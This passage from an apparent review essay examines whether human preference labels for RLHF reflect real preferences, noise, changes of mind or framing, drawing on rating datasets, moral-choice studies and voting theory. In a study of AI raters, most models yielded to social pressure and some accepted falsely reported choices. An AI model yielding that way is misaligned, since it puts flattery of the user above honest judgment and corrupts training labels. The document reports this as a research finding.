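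Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts and treat disagreement about them as evidence of differing values. Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers should first ask whether the answers are preferences at all, and they sort answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
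| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever is salient at the time | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | A misreading or a confusing task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly still unsettled | Train on it, and represent disagreement |

They propose four consistency tests to distinguish these. Developers can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or compare a rater's answers to different items about the same value. On a 100-point scale, scores within 15 points of each other count as consistent. Very different scores for an identical item suggest a non-attitude, and a large change after rewording suggests a constructed preference. A choice that changes with the order suggests that the rater is taking shortcuts. The tests can't detect when raters consistently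 interpret a question in different ways. For example, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM (20 per cent) and in 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36 per cent). They found the pairs with software that measures how close two prompts are in meaning, with a cut-off of 0.9 for PRISM and a looser 0.7 for PluriHarms.

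Both counts include cases where a careful rater could well give different scores. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, so people were scoring different text in about half of them. An appendix to the paper, using the same cut-off, gives a very different rate for PRISM of 55 per cent (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons came from prompts that the researchers thought differed in harmfulness. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked about pupils' personal details. Fewer than half of the 240 contradictions came from prompts that the researchers judged equivalent.

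The clearest evidence in PRISM is the 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to exactly the same reply from the same model. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

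These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine a stable preference about a greeting, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 cases with generic content in that category. They also looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. PRISM usually showed several chatbots' replies to an opening message together, so the greeting may have scored 100 beside worse replies and 50 beside better ones. The difference would then reflect joint evaluation rather than the lack of a view.

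For PluriHarms, the three pairs of equivalent prompts are more informative than the overall count.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

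About as many people were inconsistent about the app as about the reactor. For the app, their changes cancelled out, so the wording would barely change an average over all raters. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and one person's score went from 100 to 0. Only the reactor pair shows an effect that more raters would not remove, and one pair is little evidence of how often this happens. A follow-up survey of 15 participants by Ghafouri and colleagues found a significant wording effect in one of two pairs.

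Their most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They judged consistency by comparing how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random sets of that person's scores vary. But the prompts in PluriHarms range from benign to plainly harmful by design, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them could look inconsistent. Raters above the median for variability also scored prompts 13 points lower for harm, on average, than those below it.

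The reversals come from a simulation that drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Keeping only the less variable raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11 per cent), and keeping only the more variable raters changed it on 11 prompts. The published 18.6 per cent roughly matches the two added together, not the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The simulation did not compare these results with those from a randomly chosen half of the raters, so some of the 17 changes may be due to chance.

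### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

In a small preprint, *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone swaps their choice, as Johansson and Hall had done with photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. On half of the trials, they then saw the response they had chosen and explained why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response as their choice. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent).

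Wu's breakdown of the explanations makes this look less like blindness. In 42 cases people justified the substituted response, but in 69 they gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally picked. The other 71 explanations were too vague to classify. Many people apparently remembered their choice and either missed the swap or didn't bother to report it. AI models did most of the sorting, but Wu checked it by hand.

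The swap also came after the choice, so it did not change the answer a developer would have collected. The experiment is better evidence that raters hold these preferences loosely than that the recorded labels are wrong. Developers may have more reason to worry that Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, when random choice would give 50.

Wu then trained reward models on the same dataset after swapping the winner and loser in some of the 160,800 training pairs. With 10 per cent of the labels swapped, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on test pairs, and with 30 per cent it lost 4.5. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the damage. The gap halved when Wu swapped 16 per cent of the labels for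 the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one.

Accuracy holds up because randomly swapping fewer than half the labels shrinks a majority's lead but doesn't, on average, reverse it. If a fraction p of raters prefer A to B, and random swaps reverse a fraction s of labels, A's recorded share becomes s + (1 − 2s)p. With p at 80 per cent and s at 30 per cent, A's share falls to 62 per cent. The Borda count behaves the same way. In the earlier example with 100 raters, randomly swapping 30 per cent of the pairwise votes changes the scores, on average, from 125 to 110 for B, from 95 to 98 for C and from 80 to 92 for A, so the order stays the same. Random errors don't favour any particular response, but they make a vote less decisive and can change a close result when there are few votes.

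Swapping labels does more harm when the swaps depend on the pair than when they are random. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the closest scores, the smaller model's preference differed from that of a model trained on the original labels in 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 20 per cent for random swaps. A question's format also seems most likely to change the answer when the pair is close.

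To see whether this would affect a chatbot, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, as expected, since labels swapped half the time carry no information. Yet the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The two models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial reward models, and Wu did not run full reinforcement learning.

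Using AI models instead of human raters did not remove the problem. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. Some models seemed to catch the error by checking the reasons they had just written. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 52 per cent, although six models still caught nearly every error. Social pressure worked on almost all of them. When Wu reported the choice correctly but added that the other response was much better, the median model gave in 91 per cent of the time.

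These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on that. Across seven AI models, a change in task design shifted the labels in different directions and by different amounts, and larger models were affected too. Effects found in people did not predict the effects in AI models, so developers can't simply borrow corrections from survey research. The paper also notes that a model can give the same label every time under one design and a different label under another, equally defensible design.

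### Whether a better noise model would be enough

Someone could accept all this evidence and reply that researchers should improve their statistics rather than doubt preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this the strongest version of the standard view. Bradley-Terry models can give each rater a separate error rate, and more elaborate ones can add effects for each item.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, starts with a guess about how reliable each rater is and calculates how likely each response is to be the truly preferred one. It then recalculates how often each rater reports the true preference or its opposite, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Raters who often disagree with the estimated true preferences get low reliability scores.

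This works when raters make mistakes independently. But the method assumes that every comparison has a true answer, and it finds that answer largely through agreement. If the instructions push all the raters the same way, they will agree with each other and look reliable. Designers can correct for a frame only if they vary it. They can easily correct for order by randomising it, adding a term to the formula for being shown first, and dropping that term once they have fitted the scores. If they vary the wording as well, a model could estimate that one phrasing moves the reactor score by 15 points, but that estimate would not show which of the two scores to train on.

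Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of the reply. They say that if a rater picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and training on it is defensible. They object that a single noise model treats different problems alike. Developers should discard an answer with no preference behind it, but a constructed preference may still be evidence of what the rater values. They also argue that the errors are not symmetric, because the more inconsistent raters were more lenient about harm. This second argument is weaker, since it depends on a measure that may count careful distinctions as inconsistency.

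The distinction between kinds of answer doesn't depend on that measure, but developers may not be able to sort answers as the scheme requires. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same pattern of scores. They also didn't train any models on the sorted data, so they leave open whether filtering or reweighting answers would produce a better reward model than the noise models developers already have.

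## Telling noise from a change of mind in repeated answers

When a rater scores the same chatbot reply differently on two occasions, as some did in PRISM, there are at least three possible explanations. The rater may have made a random error, may still have been working out a view, or may have changed their mind. Researchers can partly tell these apart by asking the same people the same question several times.

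Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer response A and the rest prefer B, and each answer has a 15 per cent chance of being the opposite of the rater's real view. If everyone answers twice, about 12.75 per cent should say A and then B, and 12.75 per cent should say B and then A. Random error produces equal numbers of changes in each direction, however lopsided opinion is. If random error is the only cause, people should change their answers no more often after a week than after ten minutes. Random errors can still be more common on some questions, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts more of them when a person scores the two responses almost equally.

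If people are settling on a view with practice, their answers should change often in the early rounds and less often later. If they change their minds, they should give one answer several times in a row and then switch to repeating the other, and more of them should switch when more time passes between rounds. These switches may go mostly one way, for instance when many people hear the same argument.

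### Ten sessions on the same kidney patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared every time with the patients and their details in a new order. For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of times a person picked their more frequent choice.

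In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, stability was about 99 per cent on three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent on three controversial ones. Only five people were perfectly stable on all six. How close the two patients were by a person's own standards helps explain the changes, since people were less stable when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their own answers gave the patients similar scores. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason. On one controversial pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They were also asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

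Boerstler and colleagues add that some people may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients equally deserving can pick one of them one day and the other another day without contradiction.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Predictions matched 79.6 per cent of the time for models of the same person and 73.4 per cent for models of different people. For comparison, they fitted models to answers from an invented decision rule, applied without error. Those models' predictions matched 88.6 per cent of the time rather than 100, because each model learned from so few answers. The researchers take the gap between 79.6 and 88.6 as evidence that people changed how they decided. But a person who kept to a fixed rule and sometimes erred at random would also score below 88.6.

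### Four patterns among 404 people

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with more people. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Each session again had 60 comparisons, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. Eight facts described each patient, including years of life to be gained, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The pairs ranged from the easiest, where one patient was better on seven of the eight facts, to the hardest, where each was better on four.

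On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. The upper figure is closer to chance than it looks, because someone who tossed a coin for each of six showings of a pair would depart from their more frequent answer only about 34 per cent of the time on average.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes are not just random noise, because people changed their answers more when a pair was difficult for them, when they weighed more facts and when they took longer. This is good evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence against random error, since random error under the Bradley-Terry formula would also cause more changes on close pairs. The timing is more informative, because models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, and errors at a constant rate would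 not produce that pattern. However, the correlation was small (−0.12).

The researchers then divided people at the median, both on how stable their repeated answers were and on how well the models of their successive sessions agreed.

| Repeated answers | Models of successive sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the fact they considered most important |
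| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but weighed more facts to begin with |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed the most facts and kept changing their importance |

The group sizes don't show how common each kind of person is, because splitting at the median puts about half the people on each side of each measure. The description of the least stable group may also be misleading, because a model fitted to erratic answers tends to spread importance over many facts and assign it differently each session, even if the person has one simple rule and applies it badly. The measure of how far people's weights had moved adds up the changes between sessions, so it could never fall.

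AI models that were each trained on one person's answers made more mistakes predicting that person's other answers when the person's answers were less stable. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. The difference was only 5 points for a single language model (GPT-2) trained on half of everyone's answers, but that model did worse than the individual models in all four stability groups.

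Those gaps alone don't show that anyone changed their mind. If 20 per cent of a person's answers are random errors, even a perfect model of that person's view will mispredict 20 per cent of them. Random error can't easily explain why predictions for the least stable group got worse as more comparisons passed after training. The increase in error was statistically significant for models trained on three of the first four sessions. Some of these people's priorities apparently drifted, though the cause could have been mood, tiredness or further thought.

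### Other repeated questions

People also change their answers to moral questions other than kidney allocation. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in six different situations, then asked them again six to eight days later. In 14 per cent of cases, the person's answer moved from one side of the seven-point scale to the other. These answers moved by 3.6 points on average, so many of these people were not just hovering around the middle.

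The newest figures on AI responses come from a much smaller test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers to their own questions after three days. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. If all the changes were random, an error rate of 20 per cent on each occasion would produce that figure (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Strong preferences held in 34 of 46 cases, and slight ones in 17 of 29. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers used only strong preferences to train and test their reward model. A voting rule that counted only strong preferences would ignore everyone who leaned slightly towards an option.

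People's general statements seem to last longer than their judgments of particular responses. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 PRISM participants what they had written about two years earlier about how AI should behave. Although the share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent, 92 per cent agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited it, but the edits were small on average. Showing people their old words probably encouraged them to agree, and someone can keep endorsing a statement such as "be honest" while changing their mind about many particular answers. In the same study, people both rated and ranked four chatbots after talking to them. The top-rated chatbot was also ranked first in only about 69 per cent of trials. Few people change their minds within minutes, so most of those mismatches must come from error,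 near-ties or the difference in format.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques, gained experience, and then relabelled the same items. Their agreement with their earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper points out that perfect agreement would have ruled out any learning. If practice were leading everyone towards better answers, people should also have agreed more with each other. Agreement among experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, and among non-experts it stayed at about 0.29.

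### How the diagnosis changes the winner

The example with 55 per cent support for A shows why the cause matters. If every answer flips independently with a probability of 15 per cent, A keeps a smaller lead, as with Wu's randomly swapped labels. Its expected share is 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 53.5 per cent. If 15 per cent of A's supporters switch and nobody else does, A loses its majority, with a share of 0.55 × 0.85 = 46.75 per cent. The table gives A's chance of winning a majority when a developer draws raters at random from a large population.

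| | A's expected share | Chance that A wins, 101 raters | Chance that A wins, 1,001 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers change | 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Every answer flips with probability 15% | 53.5% | 76% | 99% |
| 15% of A's supporters switch | 46.75% | 26% | 2% |

Random error makes a small vote less reliable, but adding raters fixes this. When the switching is one-sided, adding raters only makes A's defeat more certain. Yet fewer answers change in the one-sided case, about 8 per cent compared with 15 per cent under random error. A developer who measured only how often answers changed would therefore worry more about random error, which is harmless with enough raters.

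If A lost because its supporters heard a good argument for B, B should now win. If they switched because the task tired them or the questions came in a new order, the vote has picked the wrong response.

Boerstler and colleagues describe a close result in which one patient received 52.9 per cent of the choices in a pair with 86.4 per cent stability. They say the instability makes it hard to be certain that people favoured that patient. If people departed from their usual choice at random, the true share would be slightly higher, about 54 per cent, because random error moves a majority share towards half. If they departed mostly in one direction, the true majority could favour the other patient. A different sample could also reverse the result, since only 52 people answered.

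### Pooling, recent answers and reasons

If the changes are random, researchers can pool more answers, or ask each person several times and use the most frequent answer. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions when the stakes are high and the choices are hard. Researchers can also give more weight to consistent people. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of robot behaviour, does this by having participants answer 20 scenarios twice and favouring those whose answers match. This helps if inconsistency is error, but it also penalises anyone who has changed their mind.

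If people really have changed their minds, their old answers are out of date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that ordinary training treats such changes as label noise and counts old comparisons as much as new ones. They instead multiply each comparison's penalty by γ^(T − t − 1), where t is the comparison's time step, T is the present step and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a comparison from the latest step counts fully, and one from ten steps earlier counts about 35 per cent as much.

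Such weighting makes estimates less precise when nobody has changed their mind. With γ at 0.9 and equal numbers of comparisons in each step, a simple average of the answers would be only about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted steps, however many years of data the developer had. Son and colleagues report that their method matched ordinary training when preferences didn't drift. But they simulated the drift, for example by switching from one reward model to another, so their experiments don't show how fast real raters change or which γ would suit them.

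If people are still forming their preferences, later answers should also get more weight, or developers can give raters practice before counting their answers. But a tired rater can look like one who is still forming a preference. The two groups with stable answers in the kidney study came to rely on fewer facts. Keswani and colleagues note that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices. Or they may have been saving effort, in which case their earlier, more careful choices are the better guide.

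Choices alone can't distinguish noise from a change of mind. The stability score ignores the order of answers, so a person who answers A, A, A, B, B, B gets the same 50 per cent as one who alternates between A and B. Looking at the order would separate those two people, but it would not show whether the first had met a new argument, grown tired or fallen into a habit. Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and recommend asking people for their reasons.

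The reasons people give are imperfect evidence too. At the end of the kidney study, people who had completed all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. The ratings matched their choices least well in the two groups with the most stable answers, apparently because these people reported using more facts than they did, although the difference between groups was only marginally significant. In the choice blindness experiments, many participants readily explained choices they had never made.

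## What a voting rule does when answers depend on the question

Some answers change with the way a question is asked, called its frame. A rater may consistently prefer one response when two appear side by side, and just as consistently prefer the other when they appear one at a time. Collecting more answers doesn't remove this difference, and neither answer is more recent than the other. If P(f) is the preference profile, meaning the rankings people give under frame f, then a voting rule F picks the winner F(P(f)). Changing f can change the winner even though the voters, the options and the rule stay the same.

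### One group of raters, two winners

Suppose 100 raters judge responses A and B. (An earlier example with three responses had groups of the same sizes, but the preferences here are different.)

| Raters | Responses shown together | Responses rated singly |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Favour A | Favour A |
| 35 | Favour B | Favour B |
| 25 | Favour A | Favour B |
| Result | A wins 65 to 35 | B wins 60 to 40 |

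A developer might use both formats, showing the responses together in a share p of the comparisons. A's expected vote is then 40 + 25p, which passes 50 only when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.3, A loses with 47.5 votes, and at p = 0.5 it wins with 52.5. Whoever sets p therefore determines whether A wins, perhaps without meaning to, for instance because the software shows pairs on a laptop and single responses on a phone.

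With 100 raters and p at a half, A wins about 79 per cent of the time, ties 10 per cent and loses 11 per cent, so chance still matters a little. As with one-sided switching, adding raters would only make the result follow p more closely.

Randomising the order cancelled order effects because any advantage A gains from coming second in one order goes to B in the other. The effects of showing responses together and showing them singly don't cancel in this way, so an even split between the two formats is no more neutral than any other value of p.

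The two totals also don't show how many raters' answers depend on the frame. A's 65 votes in one format and 40 in the other would also fit a group in which five people always favour A, nobody always favours B, 60 favour A only in the first format and 35 favour A only in the second. To tell these groups apart, a developer has to put the same question to the same people in both formats.

### Keeping only what holds in every frame

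Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, offer a formal way to describe people like the 25. They treat each choice as depending on the set of options and the frame, which they define as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. They warn that not everything around a choice is a frame. If a matchmaker picks different husbands for two women, the difference between the women is relevant to the choice, so it isn't a frame. In this framework, one option ranks above another if the person chooses it from the pair in every frame.

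Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, independently developed a similar relation for judging what makes people better off. Their "unambiguous choice relation" ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame and the other options.

Requiring that one option beat another "whatever else is on offer" keeps the rankings from forming a cycle. Suppose someone picks x over y, y over z and z over x when choosing from pairs, but picks x when all three are available. Because the person chose x with z available, z does not rank above x, so the rankings contain no cycle. This holds in general, because people do choose something from the full set, and they could not if every option in it always lost to another. RLHF usually collects only pairs, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that cycles can occur when the relation uses pairs alone.

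They also prove that any relation that ranked more pairs would overrule a choice, by putting some x above a y that the person had chosen while x was available. The drawback is that people's preferences can be incomplete. In the example, the 40 rank A above B, the 35 rank B above A, and the 25 don't rank the two.

The word "never" is too strict for real data. A rater with a firm view who slips 5 per cent of the time gives ten matching answers only about 60 per cent of the time, so a developer who asked ten times and allowed no exceptions would wrongly class about 40 per cent of such raters as having no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this by working with what a person would choose in each situation, which no one observes directly. Before applying their relation to raters, a developer would have to repeat questions within each frame to estimate the rate of random error, then look for changes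 between frames that exceed that rate.

### Possible and necessary winners

A voting rule now has to deal with 75 rankings and 25 blanks. *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (Konczak and Lang, 2005) defines two kinds of winner for such cases. A possible winner wins under at least one way of filling in the blanks, and a necessary winner wins under every way. A's total can be anything from 40 to 65 and B's anything from 35 to 60, so both are possible winners and neither is a necessary winner. If 51 raters had always favoured A, A would have been a necessary winner.

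With more than two options, the result also depends on the voting rule. In the earlier example with three responses, suppose the 25 raters who ranked B first, C second and A last would rank C above B if the question were framed differently.

| Rule | Winner if the 25 prefer B to C | Winner if the 25 prefer C to B | Necessary winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | C | None |
| Pairwise majority | B | C | None |
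| Borda count | B | C | None |
| Instant runoff | C | C | C |

Instant runoff gives a firm result because it eliminates B, which has the fewest first places in either case, before the 25 raters' view of B and C can matter. That is a poor reason to prefer the rule. The other rules still exclude some answers, since A cannot win under pairwise majority or the Borda count, and B cannot win under plurality, however the 25 split.

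Konczak and Lang distinguish two reasons for a blank. The voter may have a complete ranking that nobody has fully collected, or may refuse to compare some options. They think filling in blanks suits the first case better. The 25 raters fit neither description, because they readily compare A and B but reach opposite answers under different frames. Filling in one of their blanks therefore supplies the answer that one of the frames would have produced, rather than recovering a hidden ranking.

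Treating format-dependent answers as blanks can make the necessary-winner test too strict. Suppose 45 raters always favour A, 35 always favour B, ten favour A only when the responses appear together, and another ten favour A only when they appear singly. A wins 55 to 45 in both formats and, on average, under any random mixture of the two. But if all 20 blanks went to B, B would win 55 to 45, so A isn't a necessary winner. To produce that result, someone would have to know how each rater reacts and choose each rater's format accordingly. A developer worried only about a badly chosen interface can run the voting rule separately for each format and check whether the winner is the same. The stricter test makes sense if somebody might tailor the question to each rater, as an interviewing chatbot could in principle do.

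### Whether a different voting rule would help

Voting theorists have looked for rules that framing cannot influence, and they have results for one kind of framing, the order in which voters see the options. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, study approval ballots, on which voters mark every option they find acceptable. *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026) reports their finding that a rule whose winners never depend on the order must always pick the same winners, regardless of the ballots. The later paper's own result, for ranked ballots, is less restrictive. A rule based on ranks is immune to order if and only if it uses first choices alone, so plurality is immune but the Borda count is not.

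An immune rule must therefore ignore everything below first place, including the fact that most raters in the three-response example put plurality's winner last. The result also assumes that a voter's true favourite tops the ballot in any order. That assumption fails for the 25 raters in the two-response example, whose favourite changes. With only two options, plurality, the Borda count and instant runoff are all simple majority votes, so switching between them can't settle whether A or B should win.

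### When enough people are stable

How often a necessary winner exists depends on how many raters the frame affects. If a share c of raters give answers that depend on the frame, an option in a two-way vote is a necessary winner only if more than 0.5/(1 − c) of the stable raters choose it.

| Raters whose answer depends on the frame | Share of stable raters an option needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 56% |
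| 25% | More than 67% |
| 40% | More than 83% |
| 50% or more | No share is enough |

In the two-response example, A has 40 of the 75 stable raters, or 53 per cent, and needs 67 per cent to be sure of a majority however the question is asked. The first experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic is more extreme. About 46 per cent of the answers favoured the long shot in both formats, between 8 and 9 per cent favoured the safer bet in both, and the rest reversed. The long shot had 84 per cent of the stable answers but would have needed 92 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose those bets to produce reversals, so ordinary questions should produce fewer.

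People's answers also seem more stable on questions they have heard debated. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite a 2015 study of California ballot initiatives by Binder and colleagues, in which framing noticeably changed support for propositions that had attracted little attention, while vigorous campaigns greatly weakened the effect. By this evidence, a vote on a well-known controversy is more likely to have a necessary winner than a vote between two chatbot answers the rater has never thought about.

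Bernheim and Rangel prove that, as inconsistencies in people's choices shrink, their welfare criterion approaches the standard one. The outcomes it counts as Pareto optimal (those that no alternative improves on for everybody) also approach the standard ones. They conclude that small inconsistencies have only minor effects on judgments of welfare. Small inconsistencies can matter more in a majority vote, because the result changes abruptly at 50 per cent. If 49 of 100 raters always favour A, 48 always favour B and the other three answer differently depending on how the question is framed, those three decide the result.

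### What to do when there is no verdict

Lang's *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* surveys methods for choosing when too many options are possible winners. One method is to take every way the missing preferences could be filled in and calculate the share in which each option wins. In the two-response example, this gives A 79 per cent, B 11 per cent and a tie 10 per cent, the same figures as when p is a half. They match because the method treats both answers from each of the 25 as equally likely, which has the same effect as showing half of them the responses together and so implicitly sets p at a half.

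Another method is minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst case is least bad. If the developer picks A, it could trail by 20 votes (40 to 60), while B could trail by 30 (35 to 65), so the method picks A. With two options it always picks the one with more stable supporters, in effect counting the other 25 people as abstaining. That is defensible because it avoids assigning a preference to people who have no ranking that holds in every frame. But it gives more weight to stable people, whose views may differ from everyone else's. In the PluriHarms data, raters whose scores varied more also gave lower harm scores.

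A developer could also keep asking raters. Konczak and Lang show that elicitation is complete when the possible and necessary winners are the same, and in their setting new information can only rule out possible winners. Adding frames has the opposite effect. Bernheim and Rangel note that their relation can only lose rankings as it covers more situations, so a third way of asking may make some of the 75 stable raters unstable. Repeating the same format produces more data but doesn't show whether the result would hold in another format.

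The strength of people's preferences might settle some cases that counting votes cannot. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, argues that incomplete preferences can leave many or even all allocations Pareto optimal, while utilitarian methods, which add up people's welfare, can still identify a single best one. Suppose each of A's 40 supporters would gain three units of welfare from A over B, each of B's 35 would lose one, and each of the 25 would gain or lose at most half a unit. A then leads by 72.5 to 97.5 units, depending on the 25. But a developer would need welfare figures comparable across people, which ordinary votes don't supply, and ratings of strength may also change with how the question is framed. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution*, extend Bernheim and Rangel's approach to questions of distribution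 and obtain only partial orderings.

When a vote gives no verdict between responses A and B, the most cautious option in RLHF is to give them equal scores. Training then leaves their relative frequency as it was in the original language model. This is still a decision, because patterns learned from the model's training text determine what users see. If both responses are acceptable, the system could offer both or let users set their own preference.

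Some questions don't allow that. A single policy on whether to explain how to override a reactor's safety controls must either allow the explanation or forbid it. The developer should then report the range (A has between 40 and 65 votes) and state that someone chose between the possible winners.

### Discarding frames that lead to mistakes

So far every frame has counted equally, and that seems wrong if some of them lead people into mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel accept this objection and allow analysts to remove suspect situations before working out what people unambiguously choose. They count a situation as suspect if the person misperceived the options, for example by overlooking something, forgetting it or wrongly predicting the consequences. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and nobody concludes that they prefer being hit by a car.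 In Bernheim and Rangel's definition, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that the person's choices in other situations contradict. (Bernheim later wrote, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that he no longer fully agreed with all his earlier positions, including those in the published 2009 version of this work.)

In the two-response example, A wins if the developer discards single ratings, and B wins if the developer discards side-by-side comparisons. A developer who may discard frames therefore has as much power over the result as one who may set p, and needs evidence for discarding a frame that doesn't depend on which response they want to win.

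Sometimes there is evidence for discarding one set of answers. In the CD player experiment, people who saw only one player and had no market figures for comparison couldn't interpret its distortion figure, so it is reasonable to discard the prices they gave. Similarly, a rater who reads only one chatbot response may miss an omission that a second response would expose.

Side-by-side comparison can also mislead, because it may draw raters' attention to a small difference in tone that users, who usually see one response, would never notice. Salant and Siegel (2018), in *Contracts with Framing*, argue that when buyers see a frame only at the point of sale, its effect on how attractive a product seems is probably temporary. An effect that appears only when raters see two responses together may deserve less weight for the same reason.

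Inattention is another reason to discard frames. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who considers only the first few options they notice and picks the best of those. Suppose a rater prefers response A but notices B first. The rater reads only B and picks it when tired, but reads both and picks A when alert. The rater has a clear preference, but no ranking holds in every frame. Salant and Rubinstein show that the relation treats the order in which people notice options the same as the order in which they prefer them. A record of which responses the rater opened would justify discarding the tired answers.

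Other grounds for discarding frames are weaker. Keeping only frames in which people's choices are consistent would not eliminate either frame in the two-response example, because the choices in both are consistent. Going by the majority of frames fails because it is easy to create more of them. A developer who added five slightly different side-by-side layouts could claim that A wins in six frames out of seven. Bernheim and Rangel add that a rare frame may be the one in which people understand their options best.

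Asking raters which format they trust doesn't settle the matter either, because that question must also be put in some format, and someone could ask whether raters trust that one. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite experiments by Jean-François Bonnefon (2010) in which people's preference between decision procedures reversed depending on whether a judgment was described positively or negatively.

The case for discarding answers is therefore strongest when specific people have made identifiable errors. Suppose response B contains a false claim, and 15 of the 25 favoured B in single ratings only because they missed it, which a short factual question after the rating could reveal. Those ratings would be mistakes in Bernheim and Rangel's sense, and discarding them would leave only the 15 people's preference for A. If nobody else's answers changed, A would have 55 stable supporters and be a necessary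 winner. The other ten, who understood the claim and like B's warmer tone when they read it alone, could stay without a ranking.

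## Why no way of asking is neutral, and who answers for the choice

Discarding mistaken answers left ten raters who understood both responses and still preferred a different one in each format. Someone has to decide which format to show them, and arguably nobody can do so neutrally.

Anyone who asks a question has to choose its wording, the options, their order, the answer scale, the information people get and the time they have. Even a designer who leaves a setting to chance has to choose the odds. Some answers vary with these settings, as the tests of rating formats found. But if the same option wins however the designer asks, the choice of settings doesn't affect the result.

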